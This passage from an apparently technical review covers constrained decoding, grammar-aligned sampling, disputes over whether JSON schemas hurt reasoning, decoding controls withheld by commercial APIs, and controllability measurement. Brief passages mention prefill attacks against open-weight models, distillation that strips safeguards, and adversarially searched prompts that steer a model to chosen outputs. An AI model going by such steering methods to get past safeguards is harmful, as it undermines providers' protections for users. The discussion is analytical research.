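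Computing $c$ exactly is usually impossible because it requires adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has $10^{250}$ continuations of 50 tokens. Rejection sampling, which throws away invalid answers, gives exactly the right proportions, but it would discard 94% of the attempts in the two-word example and an even larger share with a long and strict format.

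Park and colleagues' own method, ASAp, uses earlier attempts to improve its estimates of $c$. It begins as ordinary masking, with $c$ set to 1. Suppose its first answer is "late delivery". The model gave "delivery" only a 1% chance after "late", so ASAp lowers $c$ for "late" to 0.01. In the next attempt, "late" has a weight of 0.009 and "failed", whose $c$ is still 1, has a weight of 0.1, so ASAp picks "failed" about 92% of the time. Once it has tried "failed", it lowers $c$ for "failed" to 0.5, and the chance of picking "failed" falls to the correct 85%. The researchers proved that the estimates always converge on the right values if the method runs for long enough.

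ASAp can take a very long time to converge with realistic grammars. Park and colleagues drew 2,000 samples for each of 36 problems from the open-weight model Mistral-7B, and on some of the problems the distribution had barely moved towards the target by the end. Getting closer to the model's own probabilities had a mixed effect on correctness, since it helps only when those probabilities favour correct answers. On one programming problem, ASAp gave a correct solution in 1,588 samples and masking in 12. On another, where ASAp converged slowly and masking happened to favour the most likely output, the counts were 69 and 363. Overall, the two methods solved about the same set of problems.

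Newer methods try to get most of the correction with less computation. Özgü and colleagues train a small predictor of $c$, called SHIM, once for each grammar and model. They let the model write 1,000 answers without a mask, note which are valid, and train the predictor to estimate the chance of a valid ending from the parser state, the lexer state and the next token. During generation, they use this estimate to adjust the masked probabilities. On formula and database-query grammars, the better versions of SHIM came four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking, measured by KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions), and took at most 1.25 times as long. ASAp took up to 20 times as long as masking and was about ten times further from the correct distribution than SHIM, which would make it less accurate than plain masking in these tests.

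*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) instead uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from a valid output and repeatedly proposes changes to it. Özgü and colleagues found that one such method was 2.4 to 20 times slower than SHIM for each valid sample. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2025), Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues accept some distortion to reduce computation.

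An exact correction is possible when the grammar is simple. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) computes it for finite lists, regular patterns and balanced brackets. It also proves that the distortion persists in a class of systems that use speculative decoding, in which a fast draft model proposes tokens and the main model checks them. When there are only two labels, like the contract company's, software with access to the probabilities can score both in full and compare them. In such cases the distortion is a product-level failure that is easy to fix.

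*GrammarRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adapt the model's weights to a grammar, without example answers, instead of changing the decoding. A frozen copy of a model scores each output by how likely the output is given the input and how well the input could be reconstructed from the output. Across three tasks and three model sizes, this improved constrained greedy decoding by 9.8 points on average, with no extra computation when generating an answer. The method requires access to the weights and a new round of training.

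### The dispute over reasoning

A mask can produce the wrong label, as the two-label example shows. Having to answer in a fixed format may also make models worse at solving problems. According to Nguyen and colleagues, *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) reported that models were less accurate when they reasoned inside a JSON schema than in ordinary prose. The company dottxt, which develops the constrained-decoding library Outlines, replied the same year in *Say What You Mean* that the comparison was unfair.

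In March 2026, Reddy, Walker and colleagues again blamed the mask in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* and proposed a mechanism. Their term "feasible mass", written $Z_t$, is the total probability that the model gives to the legal tokens. If the model would naturally start with "Ok" but the mask forces a curly bracket, the feasible mass is tiny and the engine has to scale it up enormously. The model then has to continue from a beginning that it would hardly ever have written. Each step shifts the distribution by $\log(1/Z_t)$ in KL divergence, and the shifts add up over the answer. In one of their examples, the model had to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and return only an answer field. It returned 27, the value of 2x − 1, instead of the correct answer, 14.

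Their remedy is to let the model write a free draft first. The software then adds the draft to the prompt and runs constrained decoding for the final answer. After a draft that ended in 14, the model gave nearly all its probability to 14. The draft also gave the model room to do the algebra, which a single answer field doesn't provide. This example therefore can't separate the effect of the mask from the lack of space to work.

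The benchmark results are less open to that objection, because the schemas for the two main mathematics tests included a list of steps before the answer. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, drafting first raised the score of a model with 1 billion weights from 15.24% to 39.04%, and that of a model with 14 billion from 86.43% to 95.15%. These scores count only answers that were both right and valid. The average score across six models and four benchmarks rose from 32.9% to 43.5%.

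Reddy and colleagues also tried to separate the mask's effect from the prompt's. On MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems, describing the schema in the prompt lowered the score by at most 5.2 points, and adding the mask lowered it by a further 9 to 28. For these figures, the researchers counted a right answer in any form, even one that a program couldn't read. For their main results, they scored the same benchmark strictly. The table below compares the two scorings, as percentages of problems. It assumes that both used the same prompt to describe the schema, as the paper's descriptions suggest.

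| Model size | Prompt only, right in any form | Prompt only, right and valid | Masking, right and valid | Draft then masking, right and valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 20.6 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| 1.5B | 41.4 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| 3B | 50.3 | 30.0 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| 7B | 71.2 | 40.4 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| 8B | 38.0 | 27.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| 14B | 70.8 | 47.0 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

For a program that rejects invalid JSON, masking alone made almost no difference on this benchmark. Without the mask, the largest model answered 70.8% of the problems correctly, but only 47.0% both correctly and in valid form. With the mask, every answer should have been valid, but only 47.6% were correct. A developer willing to extract answers from invalid output would have gotten many more correct ones without the mask. Drafting an answer first recovered about half of the accuracy lost with the mask.

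The other two benchmarks gave opposite results when masking was compared with prompting alone. On FOLIO, which requires translating sentences into a strict logical notation, prompting alone never got more than 1% right and valid, while masking got 15% to 23%. On GSM-Symbolic, where the answer is a formula, masking lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 44% to 37%. However, the printed prompt for the unmasked runs specifies START and END markers around the formula, while the grammar for the masked runs requires double angle brackets. If the masked runs used the same prompt, the model was instructed to write one format while the mask forced another.

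### Small models and a calendar

Two months later Ray reported apparently stronger evidence against masking. The main test used three models with fewer than 2 billion weights on short puzzles. When a hard schema replaced a request for JSON in the prompt, the share of valid outputs rose from 61.5% to 100%, while the share of right answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. As with Reddy and colleagues' results, much of the drop disappears under strict scoring, which counts only right answers that a program can also use. That share went from 12.0% to 11.0%, a difference within the margin of error. One of the three models, SmolLM2, did better with the schema because it was so bad at writing JSON without one.

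The calendar test is harder to explain away. Ray asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries, using either a prompt or a hard schema to set the format. Every output was valid, but the share with the right details fell from 91.5% with the prompt to 48.0% with the schema. Of the schema's 104 failures, 102 had a wrong duration and no other error. Because checking only validity would miss these errors, Ray recommends counting valid but wrong outputs separately.

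### A proof that masking does no harm

In October 2026 Nguyen and colleagues argued that such losses come mostly from differences in prompts and formats. Their argument starts with a proof. Take a complete valid answer $Y$ with the tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$. Multiplying the masked probabilities of its tokens gives

$q(Y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \dfrac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{Z_t} = \dfrac{p(Y)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \;\ge\; p(Y)$

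Each $Z_t$ is a sum of some of the model's probabilities, so it is at most 1, and dividing by it can't make the result smaller. Masking therefore never lowers the probability of a valid answer, including the right answer if it is valid. At a temperature of 0, if the model gives a right and valid answer without the mask, it picks the same tokens with the mask, because none of them are illegal.

The proof holds only if the prompt, the expected format and any reasoning before the answer are the same with and without the mask, and the schema doesn't exclude the right answer. The proof also assumes that a right answer in the wrong form counts as wrong, so it doesn't contradict the large drops that Reddy and colleagues found when they accepted answers in any form.

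The proof doesn't contradict the distortion in the contract example either. Both first words are legal there, so $Z_1$ is 1. For "late delivery" $Z_2$ is 0.01, so its probability rises from 0.9% to 90%. For "failed delivery" $Z_2$ is 0.5, so its probability rises from 5% to 10%. If "failed delivery" is the right label, the mask has doubled the company's chance of getting it, as the proof implies, but grammar-aligned decoding would have given it 85% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues compare masking with using no mask, whereas Park and colleagues compare it with an ideal method. Reddy and colleagues derived the same equation and pointed out that the divisor differs from one valid answer to another, which causes the distortion.

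The proof also casts doubt on Ray's explanation of the calendar test. If masking raises the probability of every valid answer, the extra probability can only come from invalid ones. All 200 unmasked answers in that test were valid, so the mask had almost no probability to redistribute. With the same prompt, a mask that allowed everything the schema allows could have changed very few answers, too few to halve the accuracy.

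Something else must have differed between the two modes. The engine may have allowed only one field order or spacing, while the validity check accepted others. The prompts may also have differed. The printed prompt names none of the required fields, such as "duration_minutes", yet every unmasked answer had them all, which suggests that the model was given more than the printed text. The result is still a useful warning to developers that switching on a schema mode can change more than the mask, but it isn't evidence that masking itself damages reasoning.

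### What remains under equal conditions

Nguyen and colleagues used eleven open-weight models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights. They tested ten on solving problems and used the largest only to extract answers. The tasks included GSM8K, recent competition mathematics and a puzzle in which the model joins the last letters of several names. When the prompt and format were the same, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding throughout. On GSM8K with JSON, it raised Gemma2-9B's score from 0% to 86.7% and Qwen3-8B's from 56.7% to 90.9%.

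Gains that large reflect the scoring more than any improvement in reasoning. Without the mask, models often failed because they put the JSON inside a code block or at the end of a page of prose, and the researchers counted both as wrong. A few lines of ordinary code could have extracted the JSON from many of those answers. When a model already followed the format, enforcing it changed little.

The more interesting gains came from "validity constraints", which put knowledge about the task into the schema. In the letter puzzle with four names, the answer must have exactly four letters. One model correctly listed the last letters as o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya". With a schema that required four letters, it wrote "oyaa". Constraints like this raised scores by as much as 17.4 points. The contract company could similarly restrict a date field to real dates or a clause number to the clauses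 in the contract.

Word bans are less dependable. Nguyen and colleagues asked models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" but allowed them to output only substitutes such as "Favorable" or "Disappointing". Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.8%. The researchers see promise for content filtering because most of the accuracy remained, but the result also shows that a model can express a forbidden meaning in other words.

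Some models reason less accurately inside JSON than in prose, even when the same kinds of constraints apply to both. On the four-name puzzle, with format and validity constraints in both cases, Llama3-8B scored 2.0% when it had to reason inside a JSON field and 71.0% when it reasoned freely and only the final answer had to be JSON. The gap was much smaller for some other models. Qwen3-8B did slightly better inside JSON, and the difference for Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K was two points. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the gap to the prompt and the format rather than the token mask, and their controlled comparisons support this. But a developer who requires reasoning inside JSON can still lose accuracy, even if the mask isn't the cause.

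The researchers disagree about the cause but recommend nearly the same practice, which Ray sums up as "reason free, constrain late". In Ray's small test, with 20 examples per task for each of four models, reasoning first and formatting the answer afterwards gave correct and valid answers 40.7% of the time, compared with 26.8% for a schema that held only the answer. Making a second call to the model to format the answer nearly doubles the number of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues also tested a version that uses fewer tokens, in which the model reasons in prose and the mask applies only when it reaches the final answer. This added fewer than 15 tokens per answer.

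None of the three studies tested a leading commercial model, and Nguyen and colleagues turned off the built-in reasoning mode that some of their models have. They also used simple formats with one or two fields. It is therefore still unknown how much accuracy a large model loses when it has to fill in a long, deeply nested schema.

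## Which controls commercial interfaces withhold

A customer of a closed model can mask tokens or otherwise control decoding only if the provider's API allows it. In *Don't Blame the Model*, Rosenblat argues that the large providers allow too little. The providers' documentation from late 2026 supports this for most controls, but OpenAI offers two of them more widely than the essay suggests.

Several of these controls don't work with reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before the answer that the customer sees. This reasoning can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*. Developers can't switch it off on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, two of the strongest current models.

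### Starting and branching an answer

If the contract company prefills the opening curly bracket, the model can't start with "Here are three risks". Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefill for skipping preambles, enforcing formats such as JSON or XML, and keeping a character consistent in role play. It also said that a few prefilled sentences could greatly improve disappointing results.

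Prefill also lets a developer repair part of an answer. Suppose the first two risks are right and the third is invented. The company can send back the text up to the end of the second risk, have the model continue from there several times, and keep the best version. It can also stop an answer as soon as it goes wrong and resume from the last good token. Without prefill, the model has to write all three risks again and may get the first one wrong.

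Rosenblat correctly writes that Anthropic dropped prefill with its Claude 4.6 models. The change also affected Google's coding tool Antigravity. In *Bug*, a report on Google's developer forum, a user described Antigravity sessions with Claude 4.6 models that ran normally for several turns and then crashed with the error "assistant message prefill not supported". The user suspected that Antigravity had started ending its requests with an assistant message, which the API treats as a prefill.

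Claude Fable 5.2 also returns an error for a prefill, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* recommends instructions in the system prompt instead. An instruction to start with a curly bracket makes that beginning likely but, unlike a prefill, doesn't guarantee it. For JSON, developers can get that guarantee from structured outputs, the provider's own constrained decoding. Organisations that manage their own encryption keys can't use structured outputs with Fable 5.2, so they have to check the format in their own code. Developers who used prefills to repair half an answer have no substitute.

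Reasoning may be part of the explanation. Prefill didn't work with extended thinking, the optional reasoning mode of earlier Claude models, and a model that has to start with the developer's words can't reason first. But people who run open-weight models can let the model finish its reasoning and then write the start of the answer themselves, so prefill and reasoning are compatible in principle.

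### Logprobs

Suppose the contract company sorts contracts into "standard" and "needs a lawyer", and the API returns "standard" for two of them. With logprobs, the company might see that the model gave this label a probability of 99% for the first contract and 52% for the second, and could send the second to a lawyer. Without logprobs, the company can ask the model how sure it is, or ask the same question ten times and count the answers, which costs ten times as much. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked when logprobs would return and what others were using to score confidence in the meantime.

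Rosenblat reports that Google returns logprobs for only the 20 most likely tokens, that OpenAI no longer returns any for GPT-5 models, and that Anthropic has never offered them. Even 20 would be too few if the company sorted clauses into 50 types, each starting with a different token, because at least 30 types would have no logprob.

The claim about OpenAI is too broad. In another forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users got logprobs from GPT-5.1 but errors from other GPT-5 models. One of them also found that GPT-5.1 returned neither logprobs nor an error when a request set the number of alternatives but left out a second setting.

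For the newer models, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove logprobs, temperature and top_p from their requests unless the reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. A customer can therefore get logprobs or reasoning from OpenAI, but not both, and can't get logprobs from its most capable model at all.

### Temperature and reasoning effort

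A low temperature would keep the contract software from returning the less likely label by chance. Top_p serves a similar purpose by limiting the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a set share. If "standard" had a probability of 80%, a top_p of 0.7 would leave only that label. A contributor to the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* named classification and error-free code as the tasks where such settings help. A request described in the same thread, for a temperature of 0.1, failed because the model accepted only 1.

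Anthropic withdrew the temperature and top_p settings in steps. It told developers using Claude Sonnet 4.5 to set one or the other, but not both. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, the settings had no effect in Claude Opus 4.7, but requests that included them still went through. That is arguably worse than an error, because a developer who asked for a temperature of 0 could believe that the model was using it. Claude Fable 5.1 rejects requests that include these settings.

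Both companies offer an effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons. More reasoning may make the right label more likely, but the setting doesn't make the software choose the most likely token. Reasoning also counts towards the length limit. If the contract company caps each answer at 300 tokens because it wants fewer than 50 words, a reasoning model can use all 300 before it writes a visible word, and the company pays for an empty answer. OpenAI recommends that developers who are new to these models reserve at least 25,000 tokens.

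### Formats other than JSON

Rosenblat points out that constrained decoding could enforce much more than JSON, including XML, valid chess moves, or a story that avoids certain letters, and asks providers to support arbitrary grammars. OpenAI already supports them in one place, tool calls, in which a model sends input to a function in the developer's own software. The developer can supply a grammar that restricts this input. OpenAI introduced this feature with the GPT-5 family, as described in *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*, and it also works with GPT-6 Astra.

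The contract company could use a grammar for clause references. If its software can only look up references such as "12.3(b)", the lookup fails when the model answers "the second part of clause 12.3". With a tool whose grammar accepts only a number, a full stop, a number and a letter in brackets, the model can't send the tool anything else. Without a grammar, the company has to put the reference in a JSON field, check it in code and ask the model again if it's wrong.

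OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the limits on the grammars developers can use. Developers write a grammar as a regular expression (a compact notation for text patterns) or in a version of Lark, a language for defining grammars, and several of Lark's features don't work. The API may reject a grammar that is too complex, and a poorly designed one can lead the model to produce long, repetitive text that is valid but makes no sense. The grammar applies only to the tool's input, so it can't restrict the answer a customer reads. A developer can partly get around this by creating a tool solely to receive the answer.

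Even OpenAI's JSON guarantee depends on a setting. If a developer leaves out the "strict" option for a tool, the Responses API tries to adapt the schema to strict mode. If it can't, it falls back to best-effort output and records "strict: false" in the response. A developer who doesn't check this field may wrongly assume that the output is guaranteed to match the schema.

Anthropic enforces JSON for both answers and tool input, but it no longer lets developers force the model to call a tool. If the contract software expects a call to its "save risks" tool and the model replies with text instead, nothing gets saved. Anthropic now advises developers to say in the prompt when the model should use the tool. According to Anthropic, a forced call would skip the reasoning step, so the model would reason inside the tool's input and fill it in less well. This agrees with the earlier finding that some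 models reason worse inside a JSON field.

### The hidden reasoning

Suppose the model warns of a penalty for late payment that the contract doesn't contain. The full reasoning might show that the model confused the supplier with the customer in clause 8, and the company could then name the parties more clearly in its prompt. Rosenblat writes that such a record could reveal a misunderstood question, a faulty step, or bad luck at the final token. A summary may leave out the detail that explains the error. Without the record, the company would have to remove or reword clauses one at a time until the error disappears.

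The reasoning is also text the model generated, and it is not guaranteed to show what determined the answer. It is a good source of guesses about what went wrong, but the developer still has to test them.

The three large providers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all withhold their models' original reasoning. OpenAI supplies a summary on request, and developers may have to verify their organisation first, which Rosenblat says requires a government ID. Anthropic sends no readable reasoning by default and offers only a summary. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an encrypted record with each step of reasoning and an optional summary. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, however, OpenAI asks anyone who hosts its open-weight models to return the full reasoning by default, and adds that its own hosted models won't offer it for now. This supports Rosenblat's view that withholding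 the reasoning is a policy choice.

Hidden reasoning has also made conversations harder to edit. The developer's software sends the earlier messages back with each request, along with the encrypted reasoning. On Claude Fable 5.2, the API checks whether the system prompt, the tools and all the messages before each piece of reasoning are unchanged. A company that puts the current time in its system prompt would fail this check at the second turn and get an error.

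The developer can choose to have the affected reasoning dropped, but the model may then use many more tokens. Asking two different follow-up questions about the same answer should still work, since everything before the reasoning is unchanged, but correcting a typo in an old message doesn't work.

OpenAI has meanwhile added a different kind of control, which lets developers send GPT-6 a correction while it is still working. The Responses API keeps the work already done. This helps when the request was wrong or incomplete, but it doesn't let developers rewrite the model's words.

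### Fixed versions

With a fixed version, the provider keeps running the same weights under the same name. If the contract company tests its prompt on 200 old contracts and the provider then replaces the model, the results may no longer hold. For example, Anthropic says that a line such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually stopped Claude Fable 5.1 from reasoning, but that Claude Fable 5.2 reasons anyway at medium effort and above. Some developers relied on such a line to stay within a small length limit, and with 5.2 the same request can run out of tokens before the answer begins. Developers can find this problem in testing if they choose when to switch, but would find it in production if the provider made the change under an existing name.

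Model names used to make versions easy to identify. "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929" and "gpt-4.1-nano-2025-04-14" both contain a date. The newer "claude-fable-5-2" has only a version number. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the default snapshot (the saved version that a request gets) as "gpt-6-astra", with no date. An undated name can still refer to fixed weights, but customers can't tell from the name whether it does.

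Providers also retire model versions. According to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, Amazon's cloud service will keep the model until at least 8 September 2027, a year after launching it. A company that downloads open weights can keep using them as long as it has hardware to run them. Anyone else has to repeat their tests regularly and again before each retirement.

### The providers compared

The table shows which controls developers could use in late 2026. Rosenblat is the source for the last column, the entry on Google's logprobs, and OpenAI's lack of prefill. A dash marks a point that both Rosenblat and Google's guides to Gemini's reasoning leave unresolved.

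| Control | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2) | Google (Gemini) | Open-weight model on own server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | No | No | — | Yes |
| Logprobs | No, but some other GPT-6 models allow them with reasoning off | No | 20 most likely tokens | All tokens |
| Temperature and top_p | No, with the same exception | No | — | Yes |
| Enforced formats | JSON, plus other grammars for tool input | JSON | JSON | Any grammar the engine supports |
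| Reasoning text | Summary | Summary | Summary | Full text |
| Switching reasoning off | No, but some other GPT-6 models allow it | No | Google Cloud excludes Gemini 4 from the "minimal" level | Depends on the model |
| Fixed version | Undated name | Version number | — | Yes, the developer keeps the weights |

### Why providers withhold them

Anthropic gives its fullest explanation for the check on edited conversations. *Preserved thinking* accepts that developers have legitimate reasons to edit earlier messages but says such edits are also common in distillation, which rivals carry out on an industrial scale with thousands of fake accounts. A model trained this way can gain abilities without the safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. Anthropic applied the check to new accounts first because most of the abuse came from them, and extended it to all accounts with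 the 5.2 models.

Rosenblat replies that secrecy may also drive developers to cheaper and more open models, and cites DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model that quickly topped American app stores. However, people don't choose a chat app for its logprobs, so the app's popularity is weak evidence of what developers want. Google's decision to offer 20 logprobs supports Rosenblat better, since it suggests that at least one large provider considers the risk of distillation acceptable at that level.

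Preventing distillation explains some restrictions better than others. Full reasoning is valuable to a rival, but a lower temperature mostly produces the model's most likely answer, which the rival could also find by asking several times. Fake accounts are much of the distillation problem, but Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic offers only to verified organisations, rejects prefill and sampling settings just as Fable 5.2 does. It also checks for edited conversations, which its predecessor, Mythos 5.1, didn't do. If even verified customers can't get these controls, the advanced interface that Rosenblat proposes would need more than a stricter sign-up.

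In *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, OpenAI gives safety as its reason for showing only summaries of its models' reasoning. Rosenblat adds that hiding the reasoning lets companies leave it uncensored, and proposes treating harmful passages in it like harmful passages in an answer. The proposal would protect readers but wouldn't prevent distillation.

Prefill attacks work even against leading open-weight models. Rosenblat replies that many companies already screen prompts with a separate classifier and could screen prefills the same way. That seems reasonable, but the classifier would have to catch attacks the model itself can't resist.

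Rosenblat doesn't discuss Anthropic's argument that some controls make a reasoning model's output worse. This argument is a good reason to advise against forced tool calls but a weaker reason to prohibit them, because a developer could test whether they work for a particular task.

### Evidence that the controls help

Constrained decoding is the best supported of these controls, based on comparisons by Nguyen and colleagues. Prefill guarantees only that the answer starts with the chosen words. Whether the rest of the answer improves depends on the model and the task. Anthropic's claim of great improvements comes from a customer guide, not from a published experiment.

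The case for logprobs depends on whether they predict errors. Probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers that get a probability of 80% are right. Post-training can make calibration worse. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards. Poorly calibrated probabilities can still be useful if wrong answers tend to get lower probabilities than right ones. The contract company could check this on its 200 old contracts by comparing the probabilities of the right and wrong labels, and then choose a probability below which a lawyer should check the label.

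Reasoning makes logprobs harder to interpret. Once the model has written "so this contract is standard" in its reasoning, it will give the label "standard" a probability close to 100%, even if the reasoning could easily have gone the other way. The free drafts that Reddy and colleagues used had the same effect. Rosenblat asks for logprobs over the reasoning as well, which would show some of the points where the reasoning might have gone differently. But the reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, and many near-ties will be between two ways of saying the same thing, like "Queens" and "New York City". Turning all these logprobs into one measure of confidence is a separate research problem.

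Rosenblat supports the case for full reasoning text and branching with argument alone. The argument is plausible, because a developer who can see a mistake and rewrite only the faulty part should need fewer attempts. To measure the benefit, a researcher could give two groups of developers the same open-weight model and task, let one group use every control, limit the other to what a commercial API allows, and count the errors left in each group's finished software.

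## Testing controllability with full access to the model

A developer who runs an open-weight model on their own machine has every control that is not available through commercial APIs. If the model still doesn't produce what the developer asks for, the API can't be the reason. Researchers have used such models to measure which outputs a prompt can produce, and to test whether changing a model's internal computation gives better control than prompting.

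### Language models as control systems

Control theory uses the same few terms to describe systems as different as autopilots and central banks. The state is the system's current condition, the input is whatever the operator can change, and the measured output is the quantity the operator cares about. For a language model, the state is the text so far, and the input is what the user or developer adds to it. A function called the readout map turns the model's text into a measurement, such as a word count.

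Suppose the contract company wants summaries of a certain length. The starting state is a contract, the input is an instruction about length, and the measured output is the word count. The reachable set is every length that some instruction can produce for one contract, and the controllable set is the lengths reachable for nearly all contracts. Calibration is a separate property. A calibrated model writes about 30 words when asked for 30. A model that wrote 50 words when asked for 10, and 10 when asked for 50, could reach both lengths but would be badly calibrated.

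In *Taming AI Bots* (2023), Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues gave what they believed was the first formal definition of controllability for language models. Most possible strings of tokens are gibberish, so they looked at meanings, each defined as a set of sentences that a trained classifier treats as equivalent. They argued, mostly mathematically, that a well-trained chatbot can reach any meaning, though with small probability, and that a skilled adversary could therefore steer it to any meaning unless its designers added safeguards.

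Later that year, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, tested reachability on real models. They took passages from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and searched for a few tokens to put in front of each passage so that a chosen token became the model's most likely continuation. Their measure, k-ε controllability, allows prompts of at most $k$ tokens and requires that

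$\Pr\{y \notin R^k(x_0)\} \le \epsilon$

where $x_0$ is the passage, $y$ is the chosen token and $R^k(x_0)$ is the set of tokens reachable with such prompts. With prompts of up to 10 tokens, the token that really came next in the article was reachable at least 97% of the time, so $\epsilon$ was at most 0.03. The 75 tokens that the model itself considered most likely were reachable at least 85% of the time. The search even turned some of the least likely tokens into the most likely one with four tokens or fewer.

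These results come from 2023 models (Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b) and concern one token at a time. Bhargava and colleagues found their prompts with an algorithm that needs the model's weights, and the prompts didn't have to make sense to a person. The experiment therefore shows that a prompt that produces the desired token usually exists, but not that a developer who asks for something in plain English will get it.

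### How GenCtrl estimates a controllable set

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) measured what ordinary requests can achieve. The team, from Apple and two universities, published a method and a software toolkit for estimating controllable sets by sampling. The method uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it would also work through an API.

The software first divides the measured output into bins. For example, a tolerance of 0.1 divides a formality score that ranges from 0 to 1 into ten bins. The software then picks a random starting prompt, draws a random request, runs the dialogue for a set number of turns and records which bin the result falls into. It repeats this with many requests to estimate the reachable set for that starting prompt. It then does the same for many other starting prompts and keeps only the bins reached from every one of them.

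Too few samples could miss a reachable bin or let an uncontrollable one through by luck, so the researchers proved how many are enough. For each starting prompt, the number of requests $m$ must satisfy

$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \dfrac{\log(\delta_R/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$

where $N$ is the number of bins, $p$ is the share of random requests below which a bin counts as unreachable, and $\delta_R$ is the accepted chance of missing a bin.

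Take 10 bins, $p = 0.05$ and $\delta_R = 0.0005$. If at least 5% of requests lead to a certain bin, one request misses it with probability at most 0.95, and $m$ requests all miss it with probability at most $0.95^m$. The chance of missing at least one of the ten bins is therefore at most $10 \times 0.95^m$, which falls below 0.0005 at 194 requests.

The number of starting prompts $k$ must satisfy

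$k \ge \dfrac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$

where $\alpha$ is the share of starting prompts that may fail to reach a bin that still counts as controllable. Some bins may survive that shouldn't, so $\epsilon$ limits their total weight, and $\delta_C$ is the accepted chance of exceeding that limit. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a bin that fewer than 90% of starting prompts can reach survives $k$ of them with a probability below $0.9^k$. Setting both $\epsilon$ and $\delta_C$ to 0.05 means that this probability has to be at most 0.0025, which takes 57 starting prompts.

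The whole test then needs 194 × 57 = 11,058 dialogues. Its overall confidence is at least $(1-\delta_C)(1-\delta_R)^k = 0.95 \times 0.9995^{57}$, or about 92%. In the published experiments, the target confidence was 95%, and the software set $\delta_R$ and $\delta_C$ to reach it with as few dialogues as possible.

The bounds assume nothing about how the model works, which makes them conservative. In a check on Google's Gemma3-4B, the first bound required 104 requests, but about 40 would have been enough. The bounds also require many more requests when a developer wants to control several properties at once. Three properties with ten bins each make 1,000 combinations. If all of them were equally likely, $p$ would have to drop to 0.001, and each starting prompt would need about 14,500 requests. With 57 starting prompts, the total would be more than 800,000 dialogues.

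Cheng and colleagues state that the estimate never leaves out a controllable bin, but this seems to be true only of bins that every starting prompt can reach. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a bin that 95% of starting prompts can reach should count as controllable. But a single failure removes a bin from the estimate, so the probability that this bin remains after 57 starting prompts is only $0.95^{57}$, or about 5%. A finding of full controllability is therefore strong evidence, but a finding that a model falls short may reflect failures from only a few starting prompts.

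### What the models could and couldn't do

In the main experiment, each model had to write a story with a given percentage of formality. The models were SmolLM3-3B from Hugging Face, Qwen3-4B from Alibaba and Gemma3-4B, each with 3 or 4 billion weights. Another model wrote the conversation openings used as starting prompts. A separate neural network scored the formality of each answer. If the score missed the target, the software prompted the model again with the target, the score and whether the text had been too formal or too informal, for up to five turns.

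Without examples, none of the three models was fully controllable within five turns, and all of them leaned towards formal text. When the first request contained five example sentences with their formality levels, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B didn't. For Qwen and Gemma, a single answer after five examples covered more of the range than five turns of feedback without examples, while SmolLM3-3B gained more from the feedback.

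The feedback often made a model overshoot, so that a text that had been too informal became too formal. Sometimes the feedback hardly changed anything. Asked for 96.31% formality, Qwen3-4B produced a text that scored 99.72%. After being told that it was too formal, it wrote "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once", then replaced "at once" with "immediately", then with "without delay", and then went back to "at once". The scores stayed between 99.62% and 99.64%. They were well within the tolerance of 10 percentage points, but the model wasn't using the size of the error to correct itself.

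Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, the controllable share of the range grew with size, but calibration improved little beyond 4 billion. Without examples, even the 14-billion-weight model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing. Qwen3-4B with five examples had a median error of 0.09, so good examples seem to have helped more than extra size.

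Results on simpler tasks were better but uneven. Qwen3-4B was perfect when asked for an even or odd number, but Gemma3-4B, which had done well on formality, was not fully controllable on this much easier task. Gemma3-4B was the best of the three at producing strings of a requested length, with control over 80% of the range from 1 to 10 characters. Average word length was much harder to control. Over a range of 2 to 10 letters, the controllable share was 61% for Gemma3-4B, 18% for SmolLM3-3B and 7% for Qwen3-4B, which tended to produce stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox.

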